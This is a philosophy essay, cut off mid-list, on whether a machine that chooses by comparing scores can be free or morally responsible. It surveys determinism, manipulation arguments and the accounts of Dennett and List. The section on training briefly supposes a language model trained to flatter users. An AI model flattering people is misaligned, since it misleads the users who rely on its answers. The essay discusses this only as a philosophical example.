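# Could a machine that chooses between options be held responsible?

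## The robot that picks one of two options

Whether a machine can be responsible for what it does is a question for ethics, law and the philosophy of free will. In the robot-choice case, a robot has to take one of two options, A or B. It scores A at 0.62 and B at 0.58, and takes A because A has the higher score. The case raises the questions of whether the robot was free when it took A, whether it may vote, and whether it is legally responsible if somebody gets hurt as a result.

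Most people would probably say no each time, but a person's choice fits nearly the same description. Someone with two job offers thinks about the pay and the commute, finds the first offer slightly better and accepts it. She weighs them using neurons, which as far as anyone knows obey physical laws just as transistors do. She would have taken the second offer if it had come with more money, just as the robot would have taken B if B had scored 0.63.

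The "no" is also less firm than one might expect, at least about freedom and blame. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, asked students at Georgia State University about humanoid robots that look, talk and act just like people. One of the robots stands in a supermarket aisle for a minute holding two boxes of cereal, puts one back and buys the other. A control group read about humans who did the same things. The students gave the robots clearly lower ratings for free will and for moral responsibility than they gave the humans, although the behaviour was identical. Yet the robots' average scores lay near the middle of a seven-point scale, which looks more like doubt than denial. (The sample was 324 undergraduates at one university, so it is thin evidence about people in general.)

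### Three separate questions

Familiar cases show that the three questions can have different answers, so a robot that fails the first need not fail the other two.

A dog given two bowls will sniff both and choose one to eat from. But if it steals a sausage from the neighbour's table, people don't think it is wicked in the way a thief is. The owner may scold it as a form of training.

A company can own property, sign contracts, and lose a lawsuit, but it normally can't vote. It is a legal person, meaning an entity (human or not) that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties.

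A French engineer who lives in Tokyo is a responsible adult who is held responsible for her debts and crimes just as her neighbours are, but she cannot vote for Japan's parliament.

So making choices is not enough for blame, an entity can be liable without being human, and full responsibility does not give it the right to vote. Someone who proved that the robot was free would still need to make two more arguments.

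"Responsible" also has three senses that need separating. If a storm blows down a garden wall, the storm is causally responsible, which means only that the wall fell because of it. If a van driver knocks the wall down while reading a text message, she is causally responsible and also morally responsible, meaning that she is a fitting target of blame, because she could and should have watched the road. If she was delivering parcels for an employer, many legal systems require the employer to pay for the wall, even if it hired her carefully and trained her well. In that case the employer is legally responsible even though it did nothing wrong.

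The robot is causally responsible for whatever follows from A, in the same sense as the storm. The dispute is only over moral and legal responsibility. People do not always distinguish these kinds of responsibility when they talk about machines. Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), a blog post on survey findings, reports that people will not say that companies or unconscious robots have free will, but will hold them responsible for their actions. It suggests that this is because everyday speech does not sharply separate causing something from deserving blame for it. If that is right, a respondent who ticks "the robot is responsible" may mean little more than that the robot caused the outcome.

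A moral agent is a being that others can hold to moral duties. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties. Most adults are both. A baby is only a patient, and on most views so is a dog, since kicking it wrongs it but it has no duties to anyone. The robot-choice case is about whether a machine could be a moral agent. Whether switching the robot off could wrong it is a separate question, but some philosophers connect the two because they think a thing that cannot suffer cannot deserve blame.

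### Free will and determinism

The obvious objection to holding the robot responsible is that it had no real alternative. Given its code and inputs, option A scores 0.62 and option B scores 0.58, and the robot picks the option with the higher score. If the same morning were repeated, it would choose A every time.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterward. If it is true, the woman with the job offers was always going to accept the first one. In this debate, free will means the control over one's choices that most writers think moral responsibility requires, though they disagree about what that control consists of. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that they cannot. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (the word has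 nothing to do with politics here), hold that we do have free will, so determinism must be false. Others, called hard determinists, hold that determinism is true, so we have no free will.

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, Dennett points out that the two incompatibilist camps have much in common. He calls compatibilism the strategic favourite because the case for determinism is persuasive and everyone wants to believe in free will, but admits that nobody had yet devised a problem-free version that preserved the traditional character of responsibility.

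The robot poses a different problem for each position. A hard determinist has no difference to explain, because on that view neither the person nor the robot is responsible. A libertarian can say that the person's choice was open and the robot's was not, but then has to say what in a person escapes determination and why a machine could never have it. A compatibilist holds that determinism does not rule out the person's responsibility, so it cannot rule out the robot's either, and the difference between them has to lie somewhere else.

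If a source of true randomness made the robot take B on one morning in ten, regardless of the scores, its choices would be undetermined, but it would have, if anything, less control over them than before. The neuroscientists Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) make the same point about people in *Only what exists can cause*. They argue that if quantum noise tipped someone's decision, the result would be due to chance and not to the person's will.

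### Four machines

The word "robot" covers too many kinds of machine. Four examples, each with a feature the previous one lacks, make it easier to see which features a given argument depends on.

The first is a sorter with one fixed rule. Apples wider than 70 millimetres go left and the rest go right. In a sense it picks one of two options, but it never compares them.

The second, a chess program, does compare. The computer scientist McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, wrote the difference down as a formula for a choice between just two actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s:

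Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Result(a1, s) is the situation that the actor expects after doing a1. The rule is deterministic, because the preferences and expectations together determine one action. But to apply it, the system has to work out two futures, only one of which will happen. The sorter has nothing that corresponds to Result, since it chooses the bin directly from the apple's width. A chess program, by contrast, works out the position after each candidate move, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those.

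For McCarthy, this comparison of consequences is the simplest form of free will, so chess programs have it and, he thought, almost no animals do. He thought praise and blame require more, such as a notion of good and bad outcomes. He also saw that behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system has this kind of free will. A noughts-and-crosses program can search through its possible moves, or it can look up the right move for every position in a stored table. Both programs play identically, but only the one that searches is choosing in his sense. The same uncertainty applies to the robot in the example. It resembles the chess program if 0.62 and 0.58 are forecasts of how A and B would turn out, but it is closer to the sorter if somebody typed the two numbers into a table beforehand.

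The third robot learns from experience. Suppose that last month it scored B higher and took B, which went badly, and the scores have since shifted. The figure 0.62 came from the robot's own history rather than from a programmer, and its makers may not have been able to predict it. Many people feel that this should matter, because it makes the machine's choices less directly the choices of its makers. Nahmias and colleagues tested the idea by telling some students that the robots learned from their interactions and others that programmers had put in everything beforehand. In two studies, this made no discernible difference to ratings of free will or responsibility. One explanation they offer is that people assume any robot is fully preprogrammed, and a few sentences do not change that assumption. The result is therefore better evidence about people's intuitions than about whether learning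 changes who is responsible for an act.

The last of the four is a language-model agent, a system built on a model trained on large amounts of text. It acts through tools, for example by sending email, running code or placing an order. When asked why it took A, it produces an explanation, and if someone objects to that explanation, the agent may act differently next time. McCarthy counted the ability to report on one's choices as an addition to the simple free will of the chess program. The stated reason may not be what actually produced the choice, a doubt that can also be raised about people.

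### Where the case comes from

The robot-choice case seems to have no canonical source, and several writers use it for different purposes. Computational Complexity (2005), a blog on theoretical computer science, compares a person who has not yet decided between two options with a chess program that has not finished calculating. The program's move is already determined, but it is still fair to say that the program "has options". The post treats the human case as no different, and takes the comparison as a reason to stop worrying that determinism leaves people with nothing to decide.

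*Brother Blackford weighs in on free will* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, uses nearly the same comparison as an objection. The blogger argues that if free will is only the ability to do one thing when faced with several options, then very simple animals and computers have it too. The blogger adds that nobody says computers have free will, so the definition must have left out what ordinary people care about, which is that they could really have done otherwise. The other writer concludes from the comparison that determined people have options after all, while the blogger concludes that having options in this sense does not matter much.

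The most detailed version is probably a robot called Willy, from an essay by Tomasik (2014). Willy can do three things: greet the experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. For each action, it predicts how much of each result will follow, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. A pseudorandom generator draws new weights between 0 and 1 each day to represent changes in mood. The generator's numbers look random from outside, but the same starting value always gives the same sequence, so Willy is deterministic.

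On day 1, Willy predicts that a greeting will get one greeting in return, that feeding the bunny will produce 1.2 bunny smiles (compared with 0.3 if it isn't fed), and that breaking the jar will produce 1.5 units of smashing noise.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on greetings | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight on bunny smiles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on smashing noise | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
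| Weight on being scolded | none | none | −12 |
| Willy's action | greets the experimenter | breaks the jar | breaks the jar |

On day 1 the totals are 0.95 for greeting, 0.60 for the bunny and 0.45 for the jar. On day 2 the weights favour noise, and the jar breaks. The experimenter's shouting has no effect because the formula has no term for it. On day 5 she adds a penalty for being scolded, with a weight between 10 and 15, and Willy leaves jars alone for weeks. On day 50 she flies to Germany. Willy buys a replacement jar in advance, puts the expected scolding at 0.01, and gets 0.03 + 1.2 − 0.12 = 1.11 for smashing the old one, the highest total of any option. If it had put the expected scolding above roughly 0.09, feeding the bunny would have scored higher, assuming the bunny smiles as much as on day 1.

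Tomasik concludes that Willy has a limited degree of free will. He reasons that it weighs options without anyone else forcing the decision; that it can refrain from doing wrong, as it did from day 5 to day 49; and that it is accountable, because it gets scolded and takes the scolding into account. The first point is fair, but the other two are weaker. Willy changed on day 5 because the experimenter rewrote its formula, which people can't ordinarily do to each other. That invites the reply of Miessler, a writer on security and technology, that only the creator of a deterministic algorithm can be at fault for what it does. Accountability here amounts to responding to penalties, which the dog with the sausage does too, and nothing in Willy's formula represents the jar as belonging to someone else. Tomasik can accept all this, since he regards blame mainly as a tool for changing behaviour, but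 a reader who thinks blame has to be deserved will want more. He also concedes that the story makes Willy more human than the formula warrants, since a real maximiser might have pried the bunny's mouth into a smile.

Tononi and colleagues model a person's free choice in four steps: the person imagines alternatives, thinks of reasons for one or the other, decides, and controls the action that carries out the decision. They hold that computers as currently built are not responsible for anything, however intelligently they act, because on their theory such machines have no significant conscious experience. Without that theory, the four steps don't make clear what a person has that the robot lacks. On day 50 Willy had three actions available, scored them by their expected results, selected one and carried it out. The robot whose two options scored 0.62 and 0.58 did much the same.

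## The view that a programmed chooser cannot be responsible

Someone else wrote the program of the robot that took A at 0.62, just as someone else devised Willy's formula. If that program fixed the robot's choice, it seems unfair to blame the robot and more natural to blame the programmer.

Miessler turns this excuse into a dilemma for compatibilists. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. According to compatibilists, a person is responsible for a choice if she considered her options and picked one in the light of her goals and values, even if she could not have picked another.
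2. Chess computers in the 1990s already considered their options in the light of a goal.
3. So if considering options is enough, those computers were responsible for their moves.
4. They were not responsible, because they could do only what their programming concluded.
5. If determinism is true, people can do only what their brains conclude.
6. So either chess computers are responsible or people are not.

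Miessler thinks people are not. He supports step 4 with an example of everyday blame. A 22-year-old takes a gun to a car show, hoping to impress a girl. Another man insults him in front of her, and he shoots the man dead. People who condemn him will say that he should have left the gun at home or let the insult pass. Miessler infers that blame always assumes the person could have done something else, and he challenges readers to think of an exception. (He admits that he is guessing at what people would say.)

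In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published an apparent exception to the rule that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. McKenna retells it in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Black, who also wants Smith shot, has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones is about to back out. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as guilty as he would have been without Black. Philosophers still argue about the example. If it works, a lack of alternatives isn't enough to clear a person or a chess computer of responsibility.

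The computer may instead be blameless because it cannot understand moral demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's distinction between excuses and exemptions. Someone who says "I did not see you there" offers an excuse, since she can meet moral demands in general and did not violate one this time. An exemption applies to someone who lacks the general capacity to understand moral demands and act on them. A chess program is exempt in this sense, whether or not determinism is true, because it understands nothing beyond the board. A compatibilist can therefore say that responsibility takes more than weighing options, and hold the gunman responsible but not the chess program.

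So Miessler's dilemma defeats only a very thin compatibilism. But suppose engineers built a robot with every further capacity a compatibilist could ask for. Its capacities and values would still be the engineers' work, and many people would still want to excuse it.

### Wolf's robot

The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines a robot that passes for a human being in every respect, although a programmer determines its actions, its choices and even its thoughts. She asks which attitude towards it makes sense. People respond to one another with what she calls reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. A mechanic takes an objective attitude towards a car, which may annoy him but which he would not think of punishing. Wolf concludes that only the objective attitude fits the robot. It chooses its actions, but "he chooses to perform them only because he is programmed to so choose".

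*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi) objects that Wolf's example does not really describe programming. Wolf's programmer keeps adjusting the robot's responses day by day or even moment by moment, which makes the robot more like a remotely operated submarine. Resenting it would then be perfectly reasonable, because the resentment would be aimed at the operator. Wolf's example therefore does not settle what to think of a robot whose programmer writes the code once and does not intervene again.

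The essay imagines Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs up strings and pulleys so that a gun fires when anyone opens his door. If it kills the postman, Ted belongs in a secure hospital, not the strings. Ted then builds an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends and treats everyone else as a foe. It also learns, adding a face whenever Ted opens the door and speaks to someone in a normal tone. One day the regular postman is ill, and the robot kills his substitute. The essay concludes that Ted still belongs in the hospital and the robot should be scrapped.

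It generalises from this to all machines. An agent must have original agency, but anything that people design and program has only derived agency, so no machine can be an agent. The argument is also meant to cover machines that learn by reward and punishment, since their agency would come from whoever gave the rewards. If such a machine surprises its designer by behaving well, the designer gets the credit.

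The verdict on Ted's robot is hard to dispute, but it may have a simpler explanation. The robot sorts faces much as the apple sorter sorts apples, and it could not have treated the substitute's life as a reason not to fire. For a machine that could, the verdict is less obvious, and the argument depends entirely on the premise that a designed thing can have only derived agency. That premise seems too strong. Farmers have bred sheepdogs for generations and train each one with rewards, but when a sheepdog bites a walker, it is odd to attribute the bite to the farmer's agency rather than the dog's, even though the farmer may have to pay damages.

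### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends a much more general conclusion. He argues that nobody is truly responsible for anything, whether or not somebody designed them and whether or not determinism is true. He calls this the Basic Argument, and its steps are these:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, for example on what you want and value.
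2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in some mental respects.
3. For that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. You could make such a choice only if you already had some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, you must be truly responsible for P1, which means that you must have chosen P1 too.
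6. To choose P1 you needed earlier principles, P2, and to choose P2 you needed P3, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

In a less formal version of the argument, Strawson says that heredity and early experience make people what they are at first, and that no one is responsible for either. A short-tempered man can decide to become more patient, and he may succeed. But his wish to change and his ability to stick to it come from the character he already had.

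On this view, a robot that can edit its own weights still cannot be responsible for its choices. It edits its weights according to some rule. If it can edit that rule too, it needs another rule to do so, and the series ends with a rule that its makers put there.

Strawson uses "truly responsible" to mean responsible in a way that would make it at least intelligible for hell to be a just punishment. He thinks most people believe they have this kind of responsibility, and he traces the belief to ordinary moments of choice. Suppose you go out to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone on the steps of the shop is shaking a tin for Oxfam. Whatever you believe about physics, it seems completely up to you whether you give the money away. Strawson reports that his argument against this kind of responsibility convinced all but two of the students he discussed it with over fifteen years.

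Critics mostly attack step 2. McKenna objects to the closely related requirement that an agent must contribute something to her action that nothing outside her was sufficient to produce. He says the requirement may well be true but merely expresses the incompatibilist's intuition, so it cannot serve as a premise against people who don't share that intuition. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation. Strawson himself allows, in *The Bounds of Freedom*, that people can be fully responsible in an important compatibilist sense, and denies only that this amounts to ultimate responsibility.

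Even if the Basic Argument is sound, no one can use it to excuse the robot while blaming the programmer. The programmer's character also came from heredity and experience, so by the same argument she is not responsible either. Miessler blames the algorithm's creator, but he also thinks that whatever goes wrong with a person comes from bad genes or a bad environment. On that view, a human creator is no more at fault than the algorithm.

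### Manipulated people

Other arguments start from examples instead of a general requirement of self-creation. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor cannot persuade her to spend all her time studying, so he has neuroscientists secretly alter her brain to make her care more about it. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides in light of her values and stays home, but it is hard to see the decision as fully hers.

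*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) sets out how examples of manipulation become an argument against compatibilism. The first premise is that the manipulated person is not responsible. The second is that she does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. It follows that the ordinary person is not responsible either.

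The philosopher Derk Pereboom's version uses four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills White after reasoning selfishly but otherwise normally, and he meets conditions that compatibilists commonly set for responsibility. For instance, he would respond to reasons in an appropriate range of other situations. The cases differ only in what made him selfish. Pereboom was writing about people, but three of the cases have fairly close counterparts among machines.

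| Case | Where Plum's selfish reasoning comes from | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason | Wolf's remotely controlled robot |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him long before | A robot running code written in advance |
| 3 | He grew up in a society that instilled it | A robot trained by reward |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | An ordinary person, if determinism is true |

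Almost everyone excuses Plum in case 1. Pereboom then argues that a longer delay between the programming and the murder should not matter, so case 2 deserves the same verdict, and he continues in this way to case 4. He thinks the best explanation of the first three verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and this is equally true in case 4. The responsibility at issue is what Pereboom calls basic desert. *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that a wrongdoer has it if she deserves blame just because she did wrong while understanding that it was wrong, not because blaming her would do some good.

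In the philosopher Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a man is designed from conception rather than altered by brain surgery. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She never interferes again, and Ernie grows up and thinks about his values as other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares him with Bernie, who is just like Ernie and acts as he does, but whom nobody designed. If Ernie isn't responsible, it is hard to say why Bernie should be, since they differ only in how their zygotes came about.

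People who say that a robot only does what its makers built it to do imagine makers much like Diana, the goddess who designs Ernie in Mele's zygote argument, though real engineers lack her foresight. Mele does not endorse incompatibilism. Mickelson argues that Ernie is unfree because he did not create himself, whether or not the laws of his world are deterministic. If she is right, the zygote argument supports Strawson's claim that responsibility requires self-creation, and Bernie, who was conceived in the ordinary way, would be no freer in an undetermined world.

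### Adding chance to the robot

A libertarian can accept these verdicts about Plum and Ernie and still hold that people are responsible, because some of their choices are not determined in advance. If that is the only difference between a person and a robot, an undetermined robot should be responsible too.

Suppose engineers attach a radioactive source to the robot and use the decays, which physicists usually regard as truly random, to shift each score up or down by as much as 0.05, with every value in that range equally likely. Option B now beats A whenever the noise favours it by more than 0.04. The probability of this is 0.06² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.18, so the robot takes B on about 18 mornings in a hundred, and not even its makers can predict which. But it has no more control than the robot that took B at random on one morning in ten. If it takes A on Monday and B on Tuesday, with the same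 code and the same information, only the atomic decays explain the difference.

Philosophers call this the luck objection, and Robert Kane offers perhaps the best-known libertarian account meant to avoid it. As Strawson describes it, Kane's account centers on efforts of will in hard decisions, typically when duty conflicts with desire, and does not count just any random event as a free choice. Suppose a man finds a wallet full of cash. He wants to be honest but also needs the money, and nothing settles in advance which motive will prevail. Kane answers the luck objection by saying that both options come from the man's own character and motives, so whichever one prevails, the final explanation of the choice lies in his own will. Kane adds that people help form their own characters through such struggles, so the man is also responsible for later choices that flow from his character without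 any struggle.

So Kane seems to accept step 2 of the Basic Argument and to claim that people can meet its demand. Strawson replies that the man's existing character shapes his effort, and that the man did not contribute the undetermined part. If the effort goes well, Strawson asks, "why am I not merely lucky?" He also points out that on this view nobody could know whether anyone is ever responsible, since nobody can establish that determinism is false.

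A robot can come close to Kane's description if the noise operates only when two scores nearly tie and each result shifts the weights for next time. Robots that left the factory identical would gradually develop different characters, some more honest than others. Kane could reasonably reply that the robots never struggle or try to do anything. But then the important difference is effort rather than indeterminism, and the libertarian needs to explain what effort is and why a machine could not make an effort.

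Chance doesn't remove the problem of manipulation either. De Marco and Cyr discuss Paru, a gentle woman who wakes up with murderous values that somebody implanted overnight. Until the last moment, it is physically possible for her to kill Peter, kill his twin, Pecker, or faint. She kills Peter. Anyone who would excuse a victim of the same procedure whose choice was determined will probably excuse Paru too, although her choice was not determined. But they note that it is hard to construct a convincing case like Ernie's in which the agent meets the usual libertarian conditions, so libertarians may still have an advantage there.

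### Accepting the verdict or looking at history

Compatibilists have two main replies to manipulation arguments. One is to accept that the victim is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frankfurt holds this view: even if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for the conduct that follows. Everyone's character comes from circumstances beyond their control, and he thinks it makes no difference whether those circumstances were natural or somebody else's plan.

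It is hard to believe that Plum is responsible in case 1, but McKenna argues that Pereboom's series also works in reverse. An open-minded person who starts with case 4 has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that affects responsibility, she should be undecided about case 1 too, instead of judging from case 1 that Plum isn't responsible in case 4. McKenna adds that some people change radically when they become parents or convert to a religion, without foreseeing or controlling the change, and that we still hold them responsible. McKenna's reply weakens Pereboom's argument, but it doesn't show that Plum is responsible, because the person who starts with case 4 is only undecided.

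The other reply is to find a relevant difference in the person's history. Mele compares Chuck and Sally. As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, which he freely set out to get rid of. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values while she slept and replaced them with Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. Each now kills someone. At the time, their values and their ability to reason about them are much the same, but many people would blame Chuck and excuse Sally. The natural explanation is the difference in how they came to have those values.

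Mele's condition is negative. An agent must not have values that she cannot shed and that she acquired through a process that bypassed her capacity to evaluate them. Sally fails this condition. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a positive condition, which they call ownership. An agent must take responsibility for the mechanism that produces her actions, such as her ordinary deliberation. This means recognising that her choices affect the world and accepting that other people may fairly resent or praise what she does. She must also reach these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through brainwashing or deception. Children normally do this as they grow up. Fischer argues against Mele that a positive condition is needed in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

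Neither condition excuses Ernie. Diana could choose a zygote that would grow into a man who examines his values and takes responsibility for his conduct. Mele concludes that compatibilists should call Ernie responsible, and Fischer does so in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. Fischer thinks that if a couple conceived a child with specific intentions about what he would do thirty years later, those intentions would be irrelevant to whether he was responsible for doing it. For Fischer, then, being designed for a purpose does not in itself excuse an agent. A robot would still have to meet the conditions that Ernie meets, which a chess program plainly does not.

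### Training and upbringing

Reward often does for a learning machine what a designer's explicit instructions do for a simpler one. Suppose the robot once gave B a score of 0.70, took it and received a reward of −0.5. A simple learning rule moves the score a tenth of the way towards the reward:

new score = 0.70 + 0.1 × (−0.5 − 0.70) = 0.58

That is how B could have got the figure that lost to A. A common way to train a language model is to have people or another program rate its answers, then have an algorithm adjust millions or billions of the model's internal numbers so that highly rated answers become more likely.

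This resembles an upbringing in some ways. Parents praise and scold, and children form habits as a result. A child doesn't choose her parents' standards, just as the robot didn't choose the figure −0.5. Philosophers worried about this kind of shaping in people before they discussed it in machines. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) note that Kane's manipulation argument uses *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community that modifies its citizens' behaviour, while other philosophers use evil neuroscientists. If conditioning by reward always excused people from responsibility, it would excuse most people who had attentive parents.

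The compatibilist Ishtiyaque Haji distinguishes good upbringings from bad ones by whether they leave a person able to assess her values and act against them. In his example, a child whose parents beat sweetness into her does not act from values of her own, because the beatings hold back her ability to develop. By that standard, training would count against a machine's responsibility if it removed the machine's ability to question what it instilled, but not merely because it used rewards.

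Under Mele's condition, a model at the start of training is like an infant. It cannot yet evaluate anything, so there is no such capacity for training to bypass. Retraining a finished model could be different. If the model can already weigh reasons for and against its values, and its developers replace those values without engaging that ability, the model is in something like Sally's position. Whether any existing model has this ability is a separate question. Fischer and Ravizza's condition is probably harder to meet. A model might say that it accepts responsibility only because raters gave that sentence high marks. Parents also praise children for accepting responsibility, but a child can later test what she learned against years of dealing with other people.

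One apparent difference is that developers usually train a model with a purpose in mind. To test whether a designer's intention matters, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight. If Natalie has the same excuse as Sally, the excuse cannot depend on anyone's plan. Some philosophers think the excuse does depend on the manipulator, and they use storm cases to argue for this. De Marco examines such cases in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* and finds that they give people who emphasise bypassed capacities no reason to change their view.

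The idea that intention matters also gives odd results for training. If one developer rewards flattery on purpose and another does so by accident, because the raters like agreeable answers, both models could go through exactly the same adjustments and end up with identical habits. It would be strange if only the second model were answerable for flattering people. The intention matters more for judging the developers. It may also affect who can complain. De Marco and Cyr mention a view on which a manipulated person is responsible but the manipulator has no standing to blame her. Similarly, a developer who deliberately trained a model to flatter could hardly reproach it for doing so, even if users could.

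Sally changed in one night, whereas a childhood takes years. This difference may not be enough to excuse her, since religious conversions can be quick too and don't normally excuse what converts do afterwards. Speed still seems important because a slow change gives a person time to notice what is happening and resist it with the values she still has. Months of training don't give a model that chance if it can't assess the changes along the way, while a model that could assess them might need much less time than a child.

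A developer can save a copy of a model, train it, and, if the result is disappointing, restore the copy and train it differently. This power to reset has no real counterpart in childhood, since parents cannot return a teenager to the age of five and try again. Having the power changes little if the developer never uses it, just as Black's readiness to step in gave Jones no excuse. But a developer who restores the copy twenty times, until the model makes exactly the choice the developer wanted, has achieved by trial and error some of what Diana achieved by foresight.

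## The view that a choosing machine can be free

Some compatibilists say that a designed agent could in principle be responsible, and also describe the freedom it would have. A few think that existing machines already have some of this freedom.

McCarthy sets the weakest requirement for free will, since he counts comparing the results of possible actions as a simple form of it. The comparison is deterministic, but it relies on a theory that lists several outcomes and leaves open which will happen. He thinks people feel free because they can observe the stage when they have the options in front of them.

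A system may list two futures even if it could not have brought about the one it rejected. In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) defines "can" for deterministic systems. He treats the world as a set of parts that send each other signals. To find out what a part can do, you replace its outgoing signals with any you like. The part can bring about whatever some sequence of those signals would bring about. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and never goes down. One part follows its rules and sends a 2, so the counter never shows 1. If that part had sent a 1, the counter would have shown 1. So the part can make the counter show 1, but it won't.

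By this definition, the robot that scored A at 0.62 can take B, since a different signal to its arm would make it do so. But the apple sorter can also send a 75-millimetre apple to the right, since a different signal would move its gate. McCarthy's "can" depends on where a part sits in the world and not on what happens inside it, so almost anything with an output has alternatives. The chess program, unlike the sorter, considers its alternatives, which is why McCarthy gives it a little free will and a car none.

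McCarthy also explains how a machine could have more freedom. An ordinary chess program scores each possible move and picks the one with the highest score. A human player also thinks about her options as a whole. She notices when a position is cramped, meaning that it leaves her few moves that aren't disastrous, and she tries to cramp her opponent. A robot that noticed it had too few options could arrange to have more next time. McCarthy remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

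Whether an animal has any of this freedom is, for him, an experimental question. He suggests letting an ape move a lever that sends a prize bouncing past six baffles, either to itself or to a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. An ape that practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without trial and error would probably be following the bounces in its head. (It might also have found a shortcut rule, so the result would be strong evidence but not proof.)

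### Freedom as a competence

Dennett (2017) asks for much more than a comparison of outcomes. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, he replies to the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who argues that free will is an illusion. Harris holds that a murderer was free not to kill only if he could have resisted with the universe, including his brain, in exactly the same state, which nobody could do if determinism is true.

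Dennett thinks that asking whether something could act differently in exactly the same conditions is the wrong test for any ability. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour can also do 40, but only if the driver eases off the accelerator, which changes the conditions. If someone replayed the same few seconds, the car would do 60 every time, but nobody would conclude that it can't do 40.

He makes the same point about golf. The philosopher J. L. Austin missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were, adding that further experiments might confirm this. If Austin then sank nine out of ten similar putts, most people would accept that he had been able to hole the first one, even though the grass, the wind and Austin himself would have been slightly different each time. The experiment needs that variation because an ability has to hold up when conditions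 vary.

On this view, free will is a competence that normal adults have and infants lack, and people acquire it much as they learn to read. Dennett gives an example from bridge, in which you play your ace without thinking when the six would have been better. If the moment were replayed, you would play the ace again. A mechanical doll that always plays its highest card would also play the ace, but it would do so whatever the circumstances, whereas you could have played the six if it had occurred to you. For Dennett, freedom involves a reliable though imperfect ability to adjust one's choices to changes that matter.

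The robot with two scores falls between the player and the doll. If B's score rises to 0.63, the robot takes B. But if a child is standing in the way of option A and the scoring doesn't account for children, the robot still takes A, just as the doll plays its ace. Willy had the same limitation. It broke the jar on day 2 because its formula had no term for shouting. Similarly, a chess program can handle bishops very well but can't respond to an opponent who starts crying. So on Dennett's view, a machine's freedom depends on how much of what matters in a situation can change what it does.

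Dennett also argues, more boldly, that a person who is the author of an act can be responsible for it even if they had no alternative. His 1984 paper *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise — So What?* defends this view. Elsewhere he gives the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly told his accusers that he could do no other. Dennett argues that Luther was not disowning his act when he said this.

### List's three conditions

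The philosopher Christian List takes much from Dennett but keeps the requirement that a free agent have alternatives. He thinks that Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to betray his values by doing so.

List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, also argues that a general ability is not enough. He imagines a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general ability, but she can do little to play better during the audition. It is also not enough that a person would succeed if she tried to do otherwise, because this could be true even of someone whose obsession makes trying psychologically impossible. List therefore takes "she can do otherwise" to mean that doing otherwise is possible for her there and then, which determinism seems to rule out.

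List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, turns this into a checklist that he applies to people and machines alike:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

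He assumes that a system has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions, though this may need fine-tuning. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets them, while a sleepwalker does not.

Causal control needs a definition, because a great many things contribute to any action. For List, a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two conditional statements are true:

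1. If the person did not have that state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had that state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

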